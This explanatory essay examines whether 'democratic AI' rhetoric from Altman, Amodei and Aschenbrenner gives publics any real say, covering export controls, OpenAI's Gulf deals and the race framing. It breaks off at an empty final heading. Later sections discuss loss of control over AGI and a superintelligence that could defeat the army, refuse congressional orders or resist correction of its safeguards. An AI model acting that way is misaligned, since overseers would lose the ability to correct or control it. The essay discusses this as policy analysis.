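# "Democratic versus authoritarian AI": does the framing include democratic publics?

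## What "democratic AI" has meant since Altman's 2024 op-ed

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, use "democratic AI" to mean artificial intelligence that the United States and its allies develop and spread. They use "authoritarian AI" to mean mostly China's. Altman argued for democratic AI in a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, and people have argued about the phrase since. Some take it to refer to the countries that ought to win a technological race. Others think AI is democratic only when citizens have a say in what companies and governments build.

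The op-ed by Altman, who co-founded ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, was one of three texts in 2024 arguing that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, in which he predicted a government-led American programme that he called The Project. In October Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would gain a lead in AI and then share the benefits with countries that joined.

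States race over AI mostly because of the resources it runs on. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told a Senate committee that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Under this rule, each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources. If one step requires going from $1 billion to $10 billion of computing, the next requires going to $100 billion. This is only a rule of thumb, and Altman was asking Congress for more infrastructure when he gave it. The resources are advanced chips, data centres and electricity, which governments can count, guard and refuse to sell. Export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad, follow from this. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that only "well-enforced export controls" could keep millions of chips out of China. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his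 'democratic AI' pitch* contrasts this position with Altman's greater interest in exporting American AI to friendly countries.

### Three meanings of one word

Speakers in this debate use "democratic" in three senses and slide between them, sometimes within a paragraph.

In one sense, "democratic" describes the country that leads in a technology, so AI is democratic if that country holds elections and protects rights. A model that OpenAI trains in Texas qualifies regardless of what Texans think of it.

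Another meaning is wide access. In this sense, any technology that many people can use is democratic, including the telephone. Axios' *Altman plans D.C. push to "democratize" AI economic benefits* (2025) reported that, before a trip to Washington in July 2025, Altman planned to promise to keep AI "democratic" by getting it into as many hands as possible. OpenAI said ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, over 330 million of them from the United States.

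In the most demanding sense, AI is democratic when citizens, directly or through elected representatives, decide whether and how it is built. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* gives an example from outside AI: when Uber arrived in Taiwan, the digital minister Audrey Tang convened citizen juries to set the rules it would operate under.

Whether democracies should lead in AI is a separate question from whether their publics decide anything about it, and answering yes to the first doesn't settle the second. An elected government can build a system that its voters never hear about. Broad access to AI doesn't require democracy either, since a monarchy can give every subject a chatbot.

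### The op-ed of July 2024

Altman began with a choice between two futures. In one, the United States and allied nations advance an AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments and movements use AI to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option", he wrote, as Ma (2024) reported for Fortune in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*. The first future is democratic in that democracies lead it and many people get to use the product. Neither future includes a public decision about what to build, so Altman's framing leaves no place for voters who want the technology built more slowly or some of it left unbuilt.

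Altman feared that authoritarian regimes would hoard the scientific, medical and educational gains from AI, force companies (including American ones) to share user data, and develop new cyberweapons and new ways of spying on their own people. The op-ed uses the word "citizens" only once, in reference to this spying.

He then set the American public sector and technology sector four tasks. For security, American firms must work with the government to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and training data from hackers. For infrastructure, policymakers must work with the private sector to build far more data centres and power plants. For commercial diplomacy, the US government should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign-investment rules, and which chips, data and code may be housed in data centres abroad. For global norms, an unspecified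 "we" should think creatively about new institutions and make room in them for the global south.

Ordinary people appear in Altman's op-ed as patients whose doctors have more time for them, workers in the new jobs that data centres bring, and future engineers whom the nation should train. He never mentions voters, elections or Congress, though "policymakers" must include legislators, and elected bodies write the laws behind export controls. He was also asking governments to do more, and the day before the op-ed appeared he complained to Axios (2024) that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants". But he wanted elected officials to move quickly on a course he had already described, and left them no open question to settle.

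Altman came closest to giving the public a role when he proposed models for setting global norms. He had earlier suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments inspect one another's civilian nuclear programmes. He now added two more possibilities. One was a network of national AI safety institutes with an investment fund, from which countries that accept "democratic AI protocols" could draw money for computing capacity. The other was a body like ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, which the US government set up in 1998 and which now has representatives from around the world. Governments run the IAEA, and appointed representatives run ICANN. Whether the public had a say in the fund would depend on who wrote the protocols, which Altman did not specify. He called finding "the right decision-making body" important, but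 put more weight on democratic AI's lead, which he credited to the American political system for empowering companies, entrepreneurs and academics to build. He used democracy to explain why the industry is productive, and treated the question of who decides as secondary.

Altman wrote that there was "no third option", but he also wanted to keep talking with China. These positions need not conflict, because rivals can share a rule-making body while they compete. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still building up their arsenals.

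Critics at the time mostly disputed Altman's remedy, not the threat he described. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", which the government would subsidise. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety law, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but said they were not enough on their own. In the headline of *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, published the same day as the op-ed, the Center called for "more decisive congressional action", which is a request for public decision.

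### OpenAI for Countries

Within a year of Altman's op-ed, OpenAI was marketing a product as democratic AI. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. On 7 May OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers foreign governments something similar. The company defined AI as democratic when the way people develop, use and deploy it "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples: users decide for themselves how to work with AI and direct it, governments are kept from using it to "amass control", and companies compete freely in an open market.

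A political theorist would file all three under liberalism. They protect people from governments and monopolists, which matters a great deal, and a country that honoured them would be a better place to live than one that didn't. None of them gives anybody a vote. The announcement does contain one phrase in the other spirit, in a bullet point about security controls, where OpenAI is "excited to collaborate on future directions for global democratic input to shape AI". (It had paid for experiments in public input in 2023.)

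The terms of OpenAI's offer to partner countries show more clearly who decides. A partner country gets help with a data centre on its soil, a start-up fund and a customised ChatGPT for its citizens. In return, it invests in Stargate, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI coordinates each deal with the US government. In a companion paper on security, OpenAI describes its aim as a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeps the power to approve anyone who gains access to its models. The customised ChatGPT is to be AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country", a phrase that replaces Lincoln's "the people" with the needs of a country.

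Altman testified to the Senate the next day. He wanted "the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications such as ChatGPT. He called proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry, and asked instead for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four executives present whether the country needed its standards agency, NIST, to help develop AI standards. The other three said yes. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Altman was now championing democratic AI while advising a democratic body to decide less, although telling legislators that a bill is bad is not undemocratic, and the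 senators remained free to ignore him.

### Abu Dhabi, and the Gulf's money

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, became the first foreign partner later that month. OpenAI is building a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and The Preamble expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. The Emirati state already uses facial-recognition databases and tools for monitoring its critics. People working on the project said customisation meant assembling Arabic-language data without material deemed "culturally or religiously sensitive".

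The project is hard to fit under the label "democratic AI". The country has no democratic government, so if "democratic" describes a kind of state, the project qualifies only through its American owner. Wide access is possible, but the monarchy helps set the terms. OpenAI's second example of democratic AI was preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

Justin Hendrix, editor of the nonprofit Tech Policy Press, had raised most of the difficulties before the Emirati deal, in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* (2025). He doubts that "partnering closely with the US government" can be the best way to spread democratic AI while, in his view, democracy is faltering in the United States. If "democratic" describes the state behind the AI, the label's accuracy depends on how democratic that state is. He rejects the idea that there are only two options,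 since Europeans want their own technology and India hopes to offer a third way. He also worries that OpenAI will export Silicon Valley's profit-driven model "under a patriotic banner".

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes a different objection. "You can't conflate governments and humans", she told The Preamble, because human rights belong to humans. Where a government doesn't protect its citizens' free expression, a company that equips that government is "helping consolidate control over civil and political rights with AI". This seems the harder objection to answer, because it concerns how the customer government treats its citizens and so would stand under any American administration, whereas Hendrix's first point would lose much of its force under one he trusted more.

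The best reply is that Abu Dhabi would get its data centre even if OpenAI stayed away, and an American supplier at least reviews what it deploys there and can refuse. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the same Senate hearing that the race would depend on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Lisa Su, who heads the chipmaker AMD, warned that if countries could not adopt American technology, other technologies would take its place. Senators from both parties shared this concern. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, said that the Biden administration's limits on chip exports would have handed key markets to China. Cantwell, the senior Democrat, feared "another Huawei", after the Chinese telecoms firm whose equipment American officials later wanted removed from networks.

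Events have strengthened the reply. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in July 2026. The model's weights are open, so anyone can download, modify and run it, and a government that OpenAI turns away now has a good alternative. An American data centre in Abu Dhabi may well be better than a Chinese one, as the reply holds, but that argument would be just as strong if nobody had ever called the project democratic, and it doesn't answer Duffy's point about the people living there. Washington also seems to reward allies for being allies. *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) carries a 2026 headline about the United States relaxing its chip curbs for the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran.

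Anthropic faced the same problem when it needed money. In July 2025 Amodei told his staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar and that this would probably "enrich dictators". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared it with his earlier insistence that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a hard principle to run a business on. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024, but staying at the frontier had since become more expensive. Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at over $100 billion, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, and planned narrow, purely financial deals that would give investors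 no leverage over the technology.

Such deals would address the danger that a monarchy might steer Anthropic, but not the enrichment. Amodei didn't claim otherwise, and The American Bazaar quotes him as wishing "we weren't in this position". A company that believes democracies must lead, and that it has to be at the frontier for that to happen, can justify a good deal of business with autocrats.

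### How Altman puts the case in 2026

Since the op-ed, Altman's language has changed in the direction his critics wanted. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement for OpenAI dated 26 April, distinguishes access to AI from democratic decision-making about it, two things he used to conflate. "In addition to giving everyone access to AI", he writes, key decisions about it must come through "democratic processes and with egalitarian principles" and not just from AI labs. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that he told heads of government at the G7 summit in June, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". In a Financial Times op-ed on 1 July, quoted in Reece (2026), he wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", a statement with no close counterpart in the 2024 text.

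The older sense remains. At the G7 he said, "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules", so whether people get a say depends on the kind of state they live in. The US-led forum he proposed in the Financial Times would bring together government representatives and technical experts, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. This is recognisably the 2024 fund with more authority over the labs. SiliconANGLE notes that how the rules would be enforced is unresolved, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. According to a summary by the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026), he told Politico in October that he wants the United States to lead but objects to benefits for Americans alone. He also opposed licences for models a generation or two behind the frontier, even if some harm resulted.

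Under the G7 formula, companies also develop AI and citizens regulate it, which leaves companies to decide whether to develop something at all. In the Financial Times, too, Altman reserves decisions about how people use the technology for democratic processes. He has gone further once, on the speed of development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development if it began to outrun human control. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, and Axios reported that he wanted government to control both the tools and the decision to use them, under democratic processes. He was then still discussing with the White House how to build the tools.

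## The argument that democracies must lead first

Altman's op-ed presented two futures but gave little reason to think there were only two. Aschenbrenner and Amodei gave reasons, and both had in mind AI far more capable than the models of 2024. Amodei's "powerful AI" would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, each able to work alone for days or weeks. Aschenbrenner writes of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task.

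### From military advantage to permanent dictatorship

The argument starts with military advantage, which Aschenbrenner illustrates in *Situational Awareness* with the Gulf War of 1991. An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's fought the world's fourth-largest army and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could do a century of military research in less than a decade, so a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence would have an equally decisive advantage. He expects this to defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

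The Gulf War shows what happens to an army whose weapons are decades behind, but not that a short lead in AI would leave an opponent that far behind. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of the science or the frictions that could slow it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), claims only that he can't be confident nuclear deterrence would hold, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. This weaker claim is easier to accept, and it is enough for the argument, because a government can fear conquest without being certain it would happen.

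The next step in the argument is that AI could let a dictator rule without human enforcers. Past tyrants have needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to shoot. Aschenbrenner describes robotic forces that obey one leader perfectly while AI systems check each citizen for dissent, which would end the risk of coups and rebellions. Amodei agrees that human enforcers limit today's autocracies, because they refuse to do some things. This step gives the argument much of its force, because later generations can recover from an ordinary defeat but might never remove a ruler who needs nobody's cooperation.

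Rivals could in principle agree not to build such a system, but Aschenbrenner thinks the agreement would collapse. He compares it with Cold War arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more gained little. If both had gone to zero, a cheat with a handful of bombs could have dominated everyone. He thinks an AI treaty would be like disarming to zero, because a few months' head start might be decisive. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the other of already cheating. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in 2025, Amodei supported talks with China and hoped for narrow measures like those on nuclear safety, but he didn't expect them to change the competition.

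The argument is that someone will build superintelligence first, and a dictator who did so could never be removed, so democracies must lead. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he puts his faith in error correction, experimentation and competition rather than in the superiority of American values. On this view, even voters who want AI built slowly, or not at all, should want democracies to lead, because they would have no say in any decision under a permanent dictatorship.

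This is a good argument that a democratic lead is necessary for public choice, but it doesn't show that a lead is sufficient. It also implies more than Aschenbrenner concludes from it. If democracy matters because it corrects errors, voters should be able to correct the programme that builds superintelligence, where errors would do the most harm.

### The entente and The Project

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes a strategy based on this argument, called "entente", a name he credits to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up its own systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting lead to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share in AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their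 support (the carrot). Its adversaries would grow isolated until they, too, were better off giving up the contest and taking the bargain.

He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that a country could share the benefits without sharing the weapons. An American company could rent out access to a model, let Chinese researchers use it to develop cancer drugs, and block any request for help with finding nuclear submarines.

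Governments and companies operate this mechanism. In the 2024 essay, citizens mostly receive things from AI, such as better public services and help in finding common ground. Amodei worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits. He rules out coercing them and takes comfort that individuals adopt most technologies in the end. The technologies that are truly held back, like nuclear power, he writes, "tend to be collective political decisions". Someone who thinks voters were wrong about nuclear power can still think the decision was theirs to make.

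In *The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge and that the leading labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. He presents this as a forecast and has no great faith in government, but he thinks it would be reckless to leave a start-up in control of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He considers letting chief executives wield that kind of power far more radical than government control, since society decided long ago that democratic governments should control the military.

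Elected bodies would gain a good deal from this plan. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and Aschenbrenner also wants it involved to provide checks and balances. He recalls in a footnote that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, says this probably shouldn't happen again, and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. A government chain of command would answer to courts and laws, and eventually to voters, which no company board does.

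Aschenbrenner's model for the alliance of democracies is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb, and legislatures cannot debate a pact that is kept secret. He also doubts that regulation could cope with an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI and officials face life-or-death choices on ambiguous data. He expects it to be "more like fighting a war", and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function. Congress could fund The Project and vet its leaders, but Aschenbrenner calls the programme inevitable, which leaves voters who oppose it little to influence.

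### Spending the lead

Both men want a comfortable lead partly so that the country ahead can use some of it to stop and check whether it still controls its own systems. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Amodei used the same figure in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety. He also thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve.

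A delay uses up a larger share of a short lead than of a long one. If the democracies lead by 24 months, a six-month delay uses up a quarter of the lead and leaves them 18 months ahead. If they lead by six months, the same delay uses up the whole lead, and if they lead by two months, it puts them four months behind. Aschenbrenner, who also contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one, concludes that with only two months the United States would almost certainly keep racing. These figures understate the loss if the rival steals the leader's work or speeds up during the delay.

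A lead could make room for public decisions about AI. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of AI legislation are "absolutely correct" to say that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He sees export controls as a solution because, if they hold China back, American legislators can pass rules that would otherwise make their country lose the race.

It is less clear who would decide to use the lead for a pause. A company that paused alone would soon lose ground to its domestic competitors, so Amodei looks to law, which binds them all. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the decision falls to the chain of command. The safety measurements look ambiguous and a three-month delay might help, but then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model's weights. The decision depends on whether the lead is two years or two months, but the public might not know which, and would see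 neither the measurements nor the reports. A legislature could get round the secrecy by setting the conditions for a pause in advance, if it were willing to. But Amodei wrote in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and light regulation, because there was so much money to be made.

### Democracies on the list of threats

*The Adolescence of Technology* still argues that democracies should lead, but warns that they could also abuse AI. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use powerful AI to seize power, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries other than China with large data centres, and AI companies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence services from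 turning on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might be able to bypass these safeguards.

He therefore wants limits at home. Democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. Anthropic later came into dispute with the Pentagon over limits of this kind. He doubts that existing law is enough, because he thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaching the constitution, and AI could turn the recordings into a picture of each citizen's loyalties. He would support new civil-liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. For autonomous weapons, he suggests oversight from outside the executive branch, so that a handful of people can't command a drone army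 by themselves. He also backs laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices.

This gives legislatures much more to do than the entente did, but nearly all of it concerns how governments and companies use and manage AI. Amodei leaves legislatures little say over whether to build it or how fast. He calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". If democracies slowed down "by mutual agreement or regulatory decree", he writes, authoritarian countries would keep going. He allows at most a slight moderation of the pace, which export controls would make possible.

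He thinks the public backlash against AI "could be a corrective" but calls it "unfocused", because much of it targets what he considers non-problems, such as the water that data centres use, and proposes remedies such as banning data centres. He also writes that the backlash gives him hope, and that the remedy for AI's dangers is the usual democratic one of persuading one's fellow citizens. He may well be right about the water, but he treats a ban on data centres only as a mistake, when it is also a public decision about how much AI to build.

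Amodei's position soon moved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei (2026) wrote that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough". In September he called for AI development to slow down. In response, Puel (2026) asked in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* whether his doctrine was changing. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Amodei had earlier told ChinaTalk that people who wanted a pause should make it their "number one task" to produce evidence of danger, which left him room to support a slowdown later. According to Bauschard, he still believes that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

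The call drew criticism from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, restated the objection that Amodei had accepted a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. In late November Amodei wrote that his essays constantly stress the need for AI to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, answered that no one had voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, "nor would they if given the chance". Elected governments could have stopped the labs and haven't, so in a sense they have decided to let them continue, but no one put that decision to the voters.

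### A race that nobody wins

All of this assumes that the winner controls what it has built. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024), who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks it probably won't. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes. He thinks the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, is a suicide race, because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that if the entente scales quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

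How far this damages the case depends on the odds. In an invented example, losing control scores 0, a democratic victory with AI under control scores 100, and a Chinese victory with AI under control scores 40. Careful development carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and a race carries a 50 per cent risk. A race that the democracies are sure to win is then worth 50, and standing aside while a careful China wins is worth 36, so racing is better. If the risk from racing rises to 70 per cent, its value falls to 30 and standing aside is better. If China would hold back whenever the democracies did, the alternative to racing is roughly the world as it is, which most people would score well above 50.

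Tegmark thinks China would refrain from building uncontrollable AI even without a treaty. Neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a machine to overthrow it, so each has its own reason to forbid such AI at home, much as each already sets safety standards for medicines and aircraft. Both could still prosper from "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's point about cheating is much weaker, because each government would be acting in its own interest and would have no agreement to cheat on.

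Commenters on the essay objected that leaders might accept some risk of losing control if the alternative was a rival's victory, and that a government could regulate consumer products while running a secret military programme. They also noted that a lasting ban would require surveillance of ever smaller computers as hardware and algorithms improve. Others thought researchers had decent plans for controlling AGI, in which case the race might not be suicidal. Amodei similarly considers loss of control a serious risk but not inevitable, and he wants democracies to lead so that they have time to deal with it. Tegmark's argument is stronger against the entente's call for democracies to scale quickly than against chip controls, which can widen a lead without anyone hurrying.

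The commenters also argued about who should decide. Tegmark predicted that a global referendum would reject replacing humanity with machines, and called weak support for democratic ideals "particularly hypocritical" in people who want to rush to AGI to defend democracy. One commenter asked what a referendum in the 17th century would have done to the industrial revolution. The question is fair, but it is awkward for anyone who justifies the race to AGI as a defense of democracy, because it implies that the public sometimes shouldn't decide.

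### If the winner stops being a democracy

Suppose instead that control works perfectly and the AI does whatever its owner wants. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that it still wouldn't matter which kind of state built the AI. If DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decided to seize power, the president could send the army, but the superintelligence could defeat it. Congress could order DARPA to hand the system over, but DARPA could refuse. Liberal democracy would then survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

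The essay describes two ways to avoid this. If AI improves slowly and control of it is spread widely, each new generation might not be strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence could refuse orders that violate people's liberties. But it would also have to refuse orders to remove that protection, so its designers could never correct a mistake in it.

One reader replied that officials would see the danger coming and step in, that DARPA's staff would probably hand the system over, and that Oppenheimer didn't use the atomic bomb to take power. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point in *The Project*. He writes that the US military could already seize the country, but that institutions and norms, including generals who refuse illegal orders, prevent it.

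This reply conflicts with Aschenbrenner's own argument about dictators. He says robot police would make a dictator impossible to remove because no human would be left to refuse an order, but they would obey an American president too. He does see the danger in companies, and warns in a footnote that a chief executive could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation because AI would already be doing most of their jobs. Yet he relies on the old checks to restrain the government. Amodei is more consistent, since he lists democracies among the threats. He also writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, and that people whose work nobody needs could gradually lose their influence over government without any coup.

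It still matters who leads, but for a narrower reason. A democracy begins with courts, elections and an opposition, which could set limits before the AI system becomes too strong for them to control. A one-party state has far fewer such checks. Laws on surveillance, on who may command autonomous weapons and on how developers train their models are useful only if legislators pass them while they can still enforce them. They would also be one country's laws. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, more than 95 per cent of the world's people aren't American and would have no say in what happened next.

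## The argument that the race framing takes the place of public decision

Americans haven't had much more say over AI than anyone else, and critics of the race framing raise three related objections. They say that the word "democratic" gives AI companies legitimacy they haven't earned, that talk of a race for survival pushes AI out of ordinary politics, and that companies consult the public only on small questions and keep the decisions for themselves.

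### Borrowed legitimacy

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses and works only if nobody notices. The charge against "democratic AI" goes like this:

1. People regard a technology as democratic, and so as legitimate, when those who must live with it have a say in it.
2. The race framing shows only that the country building the AI holds elections.
3. A country can hold elections while its citizens have no say over a particular technology.
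4. So the framing doesn't give AI the legitimacy that the word "democratic" suggests.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises Altman and Amodei as saying that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI first. That claim uses "democratic" to describe both a hoped-for future and a type of state, and connecting the two takes a further argument. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects more angrily that the companies promise democracy will flourish once superintelligence arrives, but give the public no say now in whether anyone should build it. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, but OpenAI never held the election. He gave as his reason that if he were an outsider, he would ask why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him.

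Truthdig also quotes Amodei's line "We should arm democracies with AI". Here "we" supply the AI and democratic governments receive it, so citizens appear only as people whom those governments represent. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* mocks the idea that "We (the Good Democracies)" must stop "Them (the Bad Autocracies)", but it mainly criticizes the race itself. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, while foreigners should worry about whether a state is aggressive, and it considers the United States far more aggressive than China. It proposes international cooperation through the United Nations, which diplomats could arrange without consulting voters.

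Replacing "democratic AI" with "AI from countries that hold elections" shows how much damage the equivocation does. The case for chip controls survives the change, because it rests on what a dictatorship could do with AI, but the case against regulation is weakened. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that companies used the race to argue for scrapping state AI laws and for access to copyrighted data. Otherwise, OpenAI said, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Elected legislatures write state laws, so anyone who wants to remove those laws for the sake of democratic AI can't mean AI that elected bodies control.

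It seems reasonable to object that elected governments already represent the public and can regulate AI whenever they choose. Nobody held a referendum on the smartphone, and a country that voted on every product would get very little done. This objection answers Truthdig's demand that the companies ask each of us. But a company can't easily rely on the legislature's consent while telling legislators that China leaves them no choice.

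A different reply is that democracy also limits majorities. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, contrasts "pluralist" democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, with "homogenizing" democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everyone. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim. If residents vote on everything built there, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque. He also thinks that if a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest don't care, it should still be allowed to exist. Truthdig, by contrast, argues that because AI is unpopular, companies that took democracy seriously would stop all research into more capable systems.

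Masley is persuasive about chatbots, since a person who dislikes ChatGPT can mostly leave it to those who enjoy it. But he doesn't extend the argument to everything AI companies do. He worries about existential risks that citizens "never signed up for", and compares public control over them to public control over whether one's neighbours have nuclear weapons. No one could opt out of a superintelligence that escaped human control, so the objection still applies to the most serious risks.

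### Survival and ordinary politics

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of international relations developed the theory of securitisation to explain why governments treat some dangers as emergencies and others as matters of ordinary policy. In 2001 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States and road accidents killed about 42,000, but only the terrorism led to mass surveillance and a war. According to the theory, a danger becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, usually the nation, and the audience accepts this. Secrecy, emergency spending and broken rules then seem justified, and people who object seem to be putting the country at risk.

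Critics applied this theory to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* within weeks of its publication. They argue that once a country treats a technology as a matter of national survival, its leaders stop listening seriously to proposals to slow down or share control. They also argue that whether a country treats it that way depends partly on how influential people describe it. Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence a matter of national security, dismisses a pause as "clearly not the way" and presents The Project as inevitable. If officials believe him, they may launch the programme, which would give China a reason to launch its own. His forecast would then have helped bring about what he predicted, and the important choices would already be classified.

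The theory also raises a problem for the plan to use part of a lead to work on safety, because a programme founded on winning would have to stop while it was winning. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten issues that people had presented as threats to all of humanity, from atomic weapons to biodiversity loss, and found that joint action tended to fail when the great powers put national survival first. Joint action was more successful on the ozone hole and biological weapons.

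The danger may be real even if the race framing takes the place of public decision. If Aschenbrenner is right about what a dictatorship could do with superintelligence, he should be raising the alarm, and the political effects of doing so don't refute him. Many of his critics prefer to treat superintelligence itself as the threat and to make protecting all of humanity the goal. That might well be wiser, but an emergency moratorium that great powers negotiate in private would also bypass ordinary politics and leave voters without a say.

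There is some evidence of the effect in Washington. In Lawfare in May 2026, Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that the military must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly is riskier. (Alignment means getting an AI to do what people intend.) *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has led to a "deregulation sacrifice" at home. But Amodei's call for a slowdown shows that the debate is still open, and in November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The weaker claim that race talk makes caution harder to advocate is better supported than the boldest version of the theory.

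### Is China racing to superintelligence?

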